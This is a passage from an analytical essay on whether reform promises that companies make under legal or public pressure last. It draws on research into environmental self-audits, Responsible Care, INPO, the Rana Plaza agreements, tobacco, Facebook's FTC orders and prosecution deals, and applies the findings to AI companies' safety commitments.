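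At first, the banks mostly boasted about how many of them had signed. Campaigners replied that signing took little more than a press release, and that banks avoided the rules by putting risky projects in lower-risk categories or relabelling them as ordinary corporate lending. From about 2007, the banks began to talk about implementation, transparency and enforcement, the issues their critics had raised. Haack and colleagues call this "moral entrapment". Banks that had claimed the principles as their own could not easily dismiss the complaint that they weren't following them.

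Signing created jobs inside the banks for sustainability specialists, and some interviewees described the principles as a Trojan horse that let these specialists push for more than the standard required. The specialists sometimes worked with outside campaigners. Representatives of several banks that had refused to sign said they were afraid the principles might "get out of control". These banks stayed out because they expected a voluntary promise to bind them.

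The study is weaker on what the banks did. Haack and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence of changes in individual banks, and they mainly traced a change in how banks talked. One campaigner told them that banks tended to resist a proposal, then adopt something like it years later, "very much watered down".

Entrapment depends on people who remember the promise and keep comparing it with the company's practice. A company that persuades everyone of its good character will face fewer such people, so an insincere promise probably constrains a company most when much of the audience doubts it. Boasting about a forced reform may therefore do some good, but mostly because critics remain unconvinced.

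### Does the motive matter if the conduct is reliable?

If a company is going to run the tests anyway, it may seem pointless to ask why. A teenager using a chatbot is equally safe whether the company tested it out of conscience or fear of a judge. In some ways, the company acting out of fear is more reliable. Managers who care about safety may trust their own judgement too much and drop a rule they sincerely believe has become useless, whereas a company under a court order has to ask the court first.

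This is a good reason to care less about whether a company is sincere when someone has specified the required conduct, can observe it and will punish a breach. Many of AI companies' promises do not meet those conditions.

No promise can cover everything. Gneezy and Rustichini call the day-care agreement an incomplete contract because it gave only the closing time. Suppose an AI company settles a lawsuit by agreeing to test its text chatbot with teenagers, and a year later it releases a talking companion. The settlement may not cover the new product. A company that cares about teenagers will test it anyway, while an indifferent one will ask its lawyers whether it has to. AI products change so quickly that such gaps must be common.

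Motive also matters when nobody is watching. Bénabou and Tirole describe how the introduction of postal voting in Switzerland made voting easier but meant neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communities. Much of an AI company's work is also hidden from outsiders, particularly how it uses its own models before release.

A company can also avoid learning how its decisions affect others. Bénabou and Tirole report an experiment in which people were given that choice, and many who had seemed generous chose ignorance and then acted selfishly. An AI company can do this without breaking any promise by never running a test that might produce an alarming result, which also leaves outsiders with no results to ask for.

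Finally, motive matters when enforcement is weak. Suppose finishing the promised tests would delay a release and cost a company $50 million. The penalty for skipping them is $20 million, and the regulator catches half of all breaches. A company that cares only about money expects to pay $10 million in penalties to save $50 million, so it skips the tests. Only a company that wants the tests for some other reason will run them. The regulator could make motive matter less by raising the penalty or inspecting more often.

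Even good evidence of a company's motives goes out of date. Elster points out that talk of a group's interest is only shorthand for its members' motives, and the same is true of saying that a company "cares". Its chief executive may leave, or new investors may arrive with other priorities. A consent order would still bind the company after these changes, for as long as the order lasted.

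## Do commitments made under threat last?

If pressure leads both careful and careless companies to make the same promise, some are likely to break it later. AI companies have made too few promises under pressure, and too recently, to test this. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in the US, where inspections and public records show what companies did after promising to police themselves.

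### Plants that promised to audit themselves

Under its Audit Policy, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which enforces US pollution law, may reduce or waive some of the penalties for a company that discovers and reports its own violation and commits to checking itself in future. Some companies do this unprompted, while others make the same commitment after the agency has threatened to punish them.

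Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used this difference to ask when such commitments change what a plant does. They studied US industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Their outcome measure was whether a government inspection found no violation.

Short and Toffel compared plants that had made the pledge with similar plants that had not, because compliance across a whole industry may improve for other reasons, such as cheaper filters. If both groups improve equally, the pledge has probably done nothing.

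Their main model also compared each plant with itself over time, which removes fixed differences such as a plant's location or the age of its equipment. Plants that passed every inspection or failed every one provide no information about change, so the main estimates are based on only the 832 plants, out of 7,274 in the sample, whose results varied.

The results are odds ratios, or how many times higher the odds of a clean inspection were after a pledge. To make them easier to grasp, the last column of the table converts each ratio into the pass rate it implies for a plant that would otherwise pass 69% of its inspections.

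| Plants that made the pledge | Odds ratio | A 69% pass rate would become |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explicit threat | 3.07 | 87% |
| Under an explicit threat | 1.43 (not significant) | 76% |
| Where inspections were frequent | 2.84 | 86% |
| In heavily inspected industries | 12.97 | 97% |

The unthreatened plants appear to have improved a great deal and the threatened plants hardly at all. An account in the Stanford Social Innovation Review goes further and reports that overt threats decrease compliance. An odds ratio of 1.43 doesn't support that, since any ratio above 1 is an improvement. At most, it could show that threatened plants improved less, and even that is doubtful.

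#### How uncertain is the result for threatened plants?

Only 66 plants made their pledge under an explicit threat. If their inspection results varied as often as the other plants' (832 out of 7,274, or about 11%), only about eight of the 66 provide any information.

A rough calculation shows what that does to the estimate. Suppose each of the eight plants supplies one before-and-after comparison, with *b* plants getting better and *c* getting worse. The odds ratio is then *b* ÷ *c*, and the standard error of its logarithm is

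*√(1/b + 1/c)*

An odds ratio of 1.43 from eight plants corresponds to a split of about 4.7 to 3.3, which gives a standard error of about 0.72 on the logarithmic scale. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so dividing and multiplying 1.43 by about 4.1 gives a range of about 0.35 to 5.8.

That interval includes both 1 and 3.07, so the pledge may have done nothing for these plants, or as much as it did for the plants that nobody threatened. Several inspections at each plant would narrow the interval, but pushing its upper end below 3.07 would take the equivalent of about 28 such comparisons, and this sketch has eight. The study therefore shows that unthreatened pledges worked, but it leaves uncertain whether threatened pledges worked less well, or at all.

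The EPA also chooses which plants to threaten, presumably the ones that worry it most, and those plants might have kept their promises poorly even without a threat. Matching helps with recorded differences, such as past violations, but not with unrecorded ones, such as a manager's attitude to inspectors.

#### Why a threat might weaken a pledge

Short's explanation is that self-policing needs some people at the plant who want to do the right thing, and a threat turns it into a cat-and-mouse game. This is close to the crowding-out idea that economists tested in the Haifa day-care centres. James Salzman, a former corporate environmental manager who became a law professor, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a self-audit needs the support of senior managers, which is more likely "if it comes organically than if it comes at gunpoint".

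Salzman also said that plenty of data shows big penalties improve compliance. The two remarks are compatible. An audit depends on people looking hard for their own mistakes, and it is difficult to frighten someone into doing that well, but regulators can enforce a limit on chimney emissions whatever the staff think of it.

Regulators often write compliance audits into the settlements that end enforcement cases. Short believes this doesn't help. If that is right, it would matter a lot for AI, where a promise to test or audit is an obvious settlement term. But the evidence comes from the same small group of threatened plants.

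#### Watching and past behaviour

The findings on inspections are firmer. Pledges worked better where inspectors visited often, and in heavily inspected industries the estimated share of clean inspections rose from 69.0% to 96.7%, a 12.97-fold increase in the odds. The exact size of such a large effect is somewhat uncertain in a model based on 832 plants, but its direction agrees with the result for the plants' own inspections.

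Short and Toffel found that plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through (odds ratio 0.32). This may be the most awkward finding for compelled commitments, because courts and regulators mostly extract promises from companies that have already done something wrong.

These plants were always under some pressure. Even the ones that came forward unprompted had broken the law, wanted a lower penalty and expected further inspections. The study therefore compares a threat aimed at one plant with the ordinary risk of being caught. It also measures whether plants kept their promises while inspectors were still visiting, not what they did after the visits stopped. Frequent visits seem to have helped, so it is reasonable to guess that plants would have kept fewer promises with fewer visits.

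### An industry's promise after a disaster

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme can be judged over a longer period. It was a loosely compelled commitment, since the Bhopal disaster forced the industry to act but let it choose how. From 1980 to 1990, the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%, and the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. According to King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, polls also found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so no company could repair its reputation alone.

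The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, which told companies what to do but not what results to achieve. The pollution code, for example, asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the report. One of the trade association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any.

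King and Lenox tested two opposite predictions. Members might improve faster than other companies because of meetings, shared advice and embarrassment in front of other chief executives. Alternatively, membership might make poor performers look like everyone else, which would let them ease off.

Their data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register in which US factories above a certain size have reported their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. To account for differences in danger, they weighted each chemical by the smallest spill that legally counts as an emergency. This is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of similar size making similar products.

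Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to comparable plants. But when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That method relies mainly on companies that joined or left during the study, and membership grew only from 130 to 160.

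Toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the whole industry. But after 1990, companies outside the programme began improving faster, while members continued at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members. They also concede that members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

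#### The 15.9% increase

The main weakness in this evidence is that companies chose whether to join. If the companies that found pollution hardest to cut also most wanted the good reputation that came with joining, members would look worse than non-members even if the programme helped them a little.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with instrumental variables. The method uses something that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which also puts its Louisiana plant in the programme. There is no other obvious way for the New Jersey pressure to affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change there can be attributed to membership.

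The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Plants whose owners took part in the programme raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of the average decline.

The size of that increase is uncertain. In an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. Their estimate of the programme's effect on the average plant lay between a 2% reduction and a 12% increase, which is not distinguishable from no effect. Some versions of the model gave significant increases of 7% to 9%. They found that the programme had significantly reduced pollution intensity at only about 1% of participating plants.

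So the programme may have made pollution worse or made no difference, and no version found that it made the average plant cleaner. The smoke screen is one possible reason a promise might do harm. Barnett and King found that accidents did less damage to the industry's share prices once Responsible Care existed. Companies that get this relief from a promise have less reason to keep it. Legitimacy laundering then brings undeserved praise, and the unearned trust also removes some of the pressure that would have improved the company's conduct.

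### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

The programme may have done better on gas leaks and explosions, which had frightened the public in the first place. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examined accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Its data covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001 and included 304 such accidents.

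Before adjustment, a member's plant had a 1.59% chance of an accident in a given year, compared with 1.12% for a non-member's plant. But members also ran larger and more hazardous plants. After adjusting for this and for the choice to join, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the programme reduced members' accidents from 4.31 to 1.32 per 100 plants a year, a drop of 2.99, or 69%. For accidents linked to the programme's own codes or to chemical processes, such as leaks, fires and explosions, the reduction was 5.75 per 100 plants, or about 86%. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

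These figures are less reliable than they look. They are significant only at the 10% level, so a programme with no effect would produce results this strong up to one time in ten. They also imply that, without the programme, members would have had accidents almost four times as often as non-members did, which is hard to believe even for larger and dirtier plants.

The adjustment depends on an assumption about the chemicals companies emitted. Companies that emitted mostly chemicals the law was already forcing them to cut were more likely to join a programme that also called for cuts, because joining cost them little extra. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran assume that this mix of chemicals is unrelated to accidents. They argue that scrubbing fumes and preventing explosions are different jobs, overseen by different agencies. The assumption might still fail if companies that emit those chemicals also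 run riskier processes.

A simpler method, which compares members with non-members that have similar recorded characteristics, gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, which would be a cut of about 30%. This is a much smaller benefit, but still worth having when the accidents kill people or put several in hospital.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast between accidents and pollution by how much each promise cost to keep. A company can prevent many accidents by getting its managers to pay attention. The programme was designed to get that attention through a report for the chief executive to sign and questions from other chief executives at quarterly meetings. Workers also want a safe plant, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal bills.

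Cutting pollution usually requires buying equipment or redesigning a process. The law did not limit several of the chemicals on the register, so a company that released less of them might gain nothing. Companies in the same loosely supervised programme apparently neglected their promise to cut pollution while keeping another promise that benefited them.

An AI company's promises could divide in the same way. Stronger security against intruders protects the company's secrets as well as the public, so the company has its own reason to maintain it after a regulator loses interest. A promise to hold back a model until slow tests are finished resembles the pollution code, because the company bears the delay and other people get most of the benefit.

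### Would outside checks have saved the promise?

Critics had long blamed the programme's weakness on members assessing their own performance. By the early 2000s, the association had its own reasons to change it. Performance had levelled off in some areas and few outsiders recognised the programme, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest. The share of the programme that went beyond what regulations required had also fallen, from 87% in 1988 to 25% in 2002. Much of the original voluntary promise had lasted by becoming a legal duty.

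From 2005, members had to have their systems certified by an outside body. This should have been a good test of whether verification was what had been missing. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. A companion study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019; 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado), found no discernible effect on emissions from 821 plants over the same years.

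Neither result shows that checking is useless. By 2005 the law may already have produced most of the improvement, leaving little for a certificate to add. Or the auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste and follows it, even if the waste doesn't fall. That would be the same flaw King and Lenox saw in the original codes. The same objection applies to an outside assessor who confirms that an AI company has followed its own safety framework, if the framework doesn't specify which test result would stop a release.

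The Responsible Care programme has lasted. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 and a 26% fall in employees' recorded injuries and illnesses since 2017. The council is the trade association that runs the programme. Its figures don't compare members with other companies, where injuries may also have fallen, so they can't show how much of the fall is due to the programme.

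### Other voluntary programmes

Responsible Care is only one programme, and perhaps an unlucky one. Governments have run hundreds of others that ask companies to go beyond the law in return for publicity, advice or lighter paperwork. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews the research on these programmes. US federal and state governments alone ran perhaps 200.

Coglianese and Nash judge a programme by how many companies join and how much each one changes as a result. For example, if a fifth of an industry joined and each member cut its pollution by 5%, the industry's pollution would fall by only about 1%. In practice, few polluting companies joined, and most studies that detected an effect found a small one. Members that did improve might have done so without the programme.

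Their review found that voluntary programmes work best when the government can verify members' claims and compulsory regulation is a believable alternative. This is compatible with Short and Toffel's finding about threats, because the two kinds of pressure are different. If a law might follow an industry's failure to keep its commitments, every company has a reason to keep complying, with no set end date. When a regulator sends one plant a warning letter to get an immediate promise, the plant's managers may feel they have met their obligation once they sign.

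If that is right, the strength of the pressure at its peak is a poor guide to whether a promise will last. An AI company that signs a safety agreement to end a lawsuit may do little afterwards if the lawsuit was its only worry. The same company might keep a much vaguer promise for years if it believed legislators were ready to act.

A later and larger review, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), combined 103 studies of 23 programmes. It found that programmes with more rigorous internal rules did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. The financial result matters for whether commitments last, because members that profit from a programme have a reason to stay.

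This doesn't fit easily with the certification studies, in which a stricter rule changed nothing. The review compares different programmes, which may differ in more than their rules. A strict programme may, for example, deter companies that don't intend to comply. The certification studies follow the same programme before and after one change, which better isolates the effect of the rule, but their results cover only that change in that industry. Strict rules probably help when they measure results and are hard to satisfy with paperwork alone.

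### How far are AI developers like chemical plants?

The factories in these studies worked under conditions that AI developers mostly don't share, most obviously inspection. A Clean Air Act inspector can visit a plant, compare its emissions with legal limits and record a violation, and Short and Toffel's strongest results depend on such visits. AI developers face much less inspection, since SB 53 relies on them to report on themselves. Their pledges are therefore closer to those of lightly inspected plants, which is discouraging.

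Short thinks activists can partly make up for missing inspectors, because they provide "another set of eyeballs". Activists can do this for a chatbot that anyone can test, but not for a model that a company uses only internally.

The second difference is that AI companies' conduct is harder to measure. Researchers could show that Responsible Care had failed on pollution only because US law made factories report their releases of each chemical, whether or not they belonged to the program. King and Lenox describe chemicals as one of the most measured industries, and say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. AI has no common unit like a pound of arsenic. A company can report how often its model refuses dangerous requests, but it normally chooses the requests and may choose different ones for the next model. Break-ins and escapes from test environments are easier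 to count, like accidents, but only if somebody discloses them.

An inspector can return to a chemical plant after two years and check the same chimney against the same limit, but AI products change too quickly for this kind of repeat check.

Short and Toffel started with more than 7,000 plants and still had too few threatened ones to settle their question. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a statistical comparison of the promises they made with and without a threat is unlikely to settle anything. Anyone judging these promises has to work from individual cases, with less certainty about what caused what.

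Enforcement may be easier with fewer companies, though. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the US nuclear industry's self-regulation, which Joseph Rees had earlier judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear program involved fewer companies and had the backing of a government regulator that could punish them. One agency could not closely monitor thousands of chemical plants, but it could probably do so for five or six AI laboratories if a legislature gave it the right to inspect them.

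## What kept forced reforms in place in other industries, and what let them lapse?

Individual cases show the history of a single promise, which averages over thousands of factories leave out. We can compare cases by asking what forced the promise, who could check it, who could punish a breach, and what happened once public attention had moved on.

### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

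In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Mattson (1979), in *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives*, told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, that on 28 June four industry groups had announced a national institute to set "benchmarks for excellence". It became the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities pay for it, and its teams visit their plants, collect operating data and press managers to fix the problems they find.

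No law required the utilities to do this. The NRC thought they acted because they recognized that any one utility's conduct affects all the others. A second accident anywhere might have closed every plant in the country.

Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, which examines its members closely. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, who calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO cannot fine a utility or shut a reactor, but the NRC can take a plant out of service, and insurers refer to INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium.

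Forty-seven years later, the arrangement still runs, partly because it pays. Camacho describes a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. So INPO resembles the half of Responsible Care that worked, in which chemical companies prevented accidents that would have cost them money.

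Camacho also writes that the US has had no nuclear accident since INPO began. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every utility belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members to compare, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. There have also been near misses. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had prevented.

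Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition that campaigned against a reactor in New York State, complained to a senator that INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC and that its reports could not be made public. The usual defence of this secrecy is that managers admit more to fellow engineers in private than they would on the record. That may be right, but the public still cannot tell a strict inspection from a lenient one.

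INPO now faces a new test. The NRC plans to reduce inspections at power plants, which Nieh justifies by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Dozens of new companies want to build reactors, and many of them have never run one. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. If INPO's authority depends partly on the backing of a strong regulator, the NRC could weaken INPO by inspecting less and relying on it more.

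### Two answers to Rana Plaza

In April 2013, Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building full of garment factories in Bangladesh, collapsed and killed 1,138 workers. Western clothing brands, whose labels were in the rubble, set up two rival safety schemes, each meant to last five years. According to NYU Stern (2017), mostly European brands joined unions and campaign groups in the Bangladesh Accord, while North American retailers led the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

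The Accord gave outsiders far more power. According to Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group that helped to create it, its 217 brands had to require essential repairs at their factories, give financial help to factories that needed it, and stop buying from those that missed the deadlines. According to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020), its governing committee had three brand representatives, three union representatives, and a neutral chair appointed by the International Labour Organization. The Accord also published its inspection reports.

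The contract was enforceable against the brands themselves. Unions took two of them to arbitration in The Hague, and one settled in 2018 for $2.3 million. Some American retailers refused to join the Accord because they objected to this legal liability. Their refusal, like that of the banks that did not sign the Equator Principles, is evidence that the promise had some force.

#### Which scheme repaired more?

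The Alliance reported better repair figures than the Accord. NYU Stern's *Three years after Rana Plaza* reported that both schemes were behind schedule. The Accord had completed the repair plans of 2 of its 1,667 factories, and the Alliance those of 24, or 3% of its total. According to a later Accord report, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*, 81% of the original problems had been fixed, and 107 factories had fixed all of theirs. The Alliance's last annual report claimed 93%, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*.

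These percentages measure different things. The Accord's 81% included repairs that factories had reported but inspectors had not yet verified. The Alliance's 93% covered factories affiliated with the programme, so it presumably left out any that the Alliance had dropped for failing to improve.

Some factories supplied brands in both schemes, so the two can be compared more directly. Labour groups examined 175 of these factories in a report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes. The Accord's inspection records showed that more than half still had major structural problems or lacked proper fire exits or an approved alarm system. The Alliance listed many of the factories as "on track". It disputed the report, and both sets of records could be accurate, because a factory can be on track without being finished. But a reader of the Alliance's website would have learned much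 less about the danger.

Brian Finnegan of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, asked about the Alliance's early reports, "Who's verifying the contents of these reports other than the companies?" International Business Times' *Bangladesh Garment Factories* notes that the AFL-CIO backed the Accord. Finnegan was therefore not neutral, but his question was fair.

#### After the first five years

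The Alliance closed on schedule in 2018. The brands and unions in the Accord signed new agreements in 2018, 2021 and 2023, according to the International Accord, which now coordinates them. Its *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* lists more than 240 brands and two global unions as current members, and the agreement remains legally binding.

The RMG Sustainability Council, which represents factory owners as well as brands and unions, now carries out the inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories as of 30 June 2026. Inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards and verified that 81% were fixed. Factories said they had fixed a further 7%, which inspectors had yet to check. In January 2026 the council began counting hazards from later inspections too, so the match with the earlier 81% does not mean there was no progress.

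Those later inspections found 60,413 of the hazards, or 39%, which is the best argument for keeping a reform going. Factories add machines, block exits and let equipment wear out, so a building that passes once can become dangerous again.

The council's figures for steam boilers, which can explode, give an idea of its power. Inspectors found critical defects in 641 boilers. Factories have repaired 51% of them, shut down 36% until they are repaired, and permanently closed the other 13%, so on these figures none is still running with its defect.

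Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, credits the improvement in buildings to the Accord's legal force, the unions' role in running it, and the requirement that brands stop buying from unsafe suppliers. Changes outside the agreement did not last as well. Some 228 new garment unions registered between mid-2013 and the end of 2014, while international attention was high, but from late 2014 the government, which had no contractual duty to keep approving unions, rejected a growing share of applications.

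### The tobacco industry's promise of research

In January 1954, US cigarette companies responded to news of research linking smoking to cancer by publishing "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers in 258 cities, reaching an estimated 43 million people. The companies questioned the research, assured smokers that their products were safe, and promised to pay for impartial studies. They also declared an interest in people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

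This change was forced only in the loosest sense, because the only pressure was bad publicity and the companies wrote every word. Nobody outside the industry could check whether the research was impartial, since the companies funded and controlled the body that commissioned it, later named the Council for Tobacco Research. It was also hard to punish the companies for breaking a promise made in an advertisement.

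Fifty-two years later, on 17 August 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found the major companies liable under civil racketeering law for hiding the risks of smoking and marketing to children, as the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* recounts. The American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation's *Sixteen Year Anniversary of Final Ruling in U.S. vs Philip Morris* quotes her description of "a massive 50-year scheme to defraud the public". The research council was also a defendant, but the U.S. District Court's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* exempts it from the remedies because it had dissolved by then. An appeals court unanimously upheld the ruling in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Court of Appeals Affirms 2006 Lower Court Ruling* (2009).

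Even then, punishment was slow and fairly light. The government had at one point wanted $130 billion for a programme to help smokers quit, but later cut its total demand to $14.5 billion. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* lists Kessler's remedies: a ban on terms such as "light" and "low tar", ten years of marketing data for the court, and corrective statements in the companies' own advertising. The companies fought the wording of those statements for years, and the newspaper and television versions did not run until 2017 and 2018.

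The Frank Statement shows how long a company can benefit from a promise that nobody can check. But if the court was right that the companies were deceiving the public throughout, it is poor evidence of how an honest promise decays.

### Facebook's two privacy orders

Facebook is a harder case because its first promise was backed by outside audits and the threat of fines. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that the company had told users their information was private and then repeatedly shared it. The consent order required Facebook to get users' consent before sharing information beyond their privacy settings, run a privacy programme and have an outside auditor examine it every two years. Each breach could bring a fine of up to $16,000, and the agency promised to monitor the company closely, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC approves settlement with Facebook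 on user privacy*. One commissioner dissented, partly because Facebook had expressly denied liability.

According to the FTC (2019), Facebook soon broke the order. Four months after it became final, the company removed a notice from its main privacy page warning that apps used by a person's friends could collect that person's data, even though the apps still could and did. In April 2014, Facebook announced that it would stop this collection, but the FTC alleges that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

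The auditor did not stop it either. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 audit, in which the accounting firm PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". By then, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already obtained the data of up to 87 million users through an app. The replacement order requires the assessor to gather its own evidence and not rely mainly on claims by Facebook's managers, which suggests that the earlier audit may have relied too heavily on such claims.

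#### The second order

In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a new 20-year FTC order. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance every quarter and faces civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. Facebook must review the privacy risks of each new product before launch. Independent directors oversee privacy, and the FTC can remove the assessor.

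Protti (2021), Facebook's privacy chief, wrote in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the agreement had "improved virtually every aspect of our approach" to protecting privacy. This is close to the honest announcement that a critic of legitimacy laundering would ask for, since it attributes the improvement to the regulator.

The FTC (2023) alleged that Meta, formerly Facebook, had also broken the new order. It said the assessor had found gaps in the privacy programme that posed a substantial risk to the public. It also said some app developers had kept access to user data until mid-2020, although Facebook had promised in 2018 to cut off apps that a person had not used for 90 days, and that flaws in Messenger Kids had let children talk to people their parents had not approved between 2017 and 2019. The agency proposed to stop Meta profiting from the data of anyone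 under 18, and to bar new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no material gaps. At an FTC (2024) hearing, Meta's lawyer said the company vigorously disputed the allegations.

The allegations are limited evidence against the new order. The Messenger Kids flaws date from before it took effect in 2020, and the developers lost their access within months of its start. The remaining allegations mainly concern the gaps, which the assessor found. The outside check seems to have worked much better under the second order than under the first.

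More than three years after the FTC proposed its privacy restrictions on Meta, they are not in force. Meta argues that only a federal court can change the order. The trial judge decided that he had no jurisdiction, but in 2025 an appeals court reversed him and sent the case back (MediaPost, *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). The government responds that Meta settled knowing that the law let the agency modify its own orders (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026). The two sides were still arguing before the same judge in November 2026 (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

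A state has since punished Facebook harder than the FTC did. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders misleading, on subjects including who could see users' data. *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the judge then set a penalty of $25 billion, which Meta will appeal. New Mexico sued under its own consumer law, so its case did not depend on the FTC's order. An analyst thought the penalty was unlikely to affect the value of the company, which is worth nearly $2 trillion. Even if the penalty survives the appeal, it will come more than eight years after the scandal.

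### Companies that promise reform to avoid trial

Criminal settlements provide more examples of forced promises. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors charge a company but put the case on hold, usually for a few years, and drop it if the company pays, cooperates and reforms. In a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges as long as the company meets the terms. The US Justice Department has made hundreds of these deals.

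*Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 38 corporations that faced a new federal criminal case after such a deal, and 24 of them received at least one more deal. The report concludes that the agreements do not prevent companies from breaking the law again. The count shows only that they sometimes fail, since most companies that signed one are not on the list. But the list includes only companies that the department caught and pursued a second time, so the true number of repeat offenders is surely higher.

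The department's own figure is similar in scale. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2021), Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the department before. It is hard to say whether that is a lot, because a bank with 200,000 staff has more chances to break the law than a small manufacturer, and nobody knows how often the same companies would have offended without the agreements. *Crime and Punishment*, a study of cases settled without a conviction, notes that there is little evidence about how these settlements affect later conduct.

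Companies that reoffend have faced consequences mild enough to weaken their original promise to reform. The Justice Department did not declare repeated agreements "generally disfavored" until 2022, and it still promised credit to repeat offenders that came forward (Covington, 2022). Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kaleb Byars on the Case for Judicial Review of Deferred Prosecution Agreements* describes a review of all 39 deferred prosecution agreements from 2021 to 2024. About two-thirds set penalties below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range.

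Some agreements also require a monitor, an independent outsider who works inside the company for a set time and reports to the government on whether the company is keeping its promises. *Out of Site Out of Mind* (Gallo and colleagues, 2023) found that companies committed fewer violations while the monitor was there, but the improvement did not last after the monitor left.

That is the most direct evidence from any of these cases on whether reforms last, and it is discouraging. It fits the finding that plants kept their promises to audit themselves best where inspectors came often. But prosecutors presumably single out the companies that worry them most, as the EPA does with its threats, so these companies may be the most likely to slip back anyway.

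### Which conditions recur in the cases that held?

The famous cases are not a representative sample. People remember Facebook's first order because it failed so publicly, and writers on regulation often cite INPO because it is an exception. Hardly anyone writes about a dull order that a company obeyed for 20 years or quietly ignored. So any feature that the successes share might be just as common among forgotten failures.

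The Accord and the Alliance are the best pair to compare, because they responded to the same disaster in the same country at the same time. But each brand chose which scheme to join, and those willing to sign a binding contract may have been more serious to begin with.

| Promise | What forced it | Who could check | Who could punish a breach | After attention moved on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
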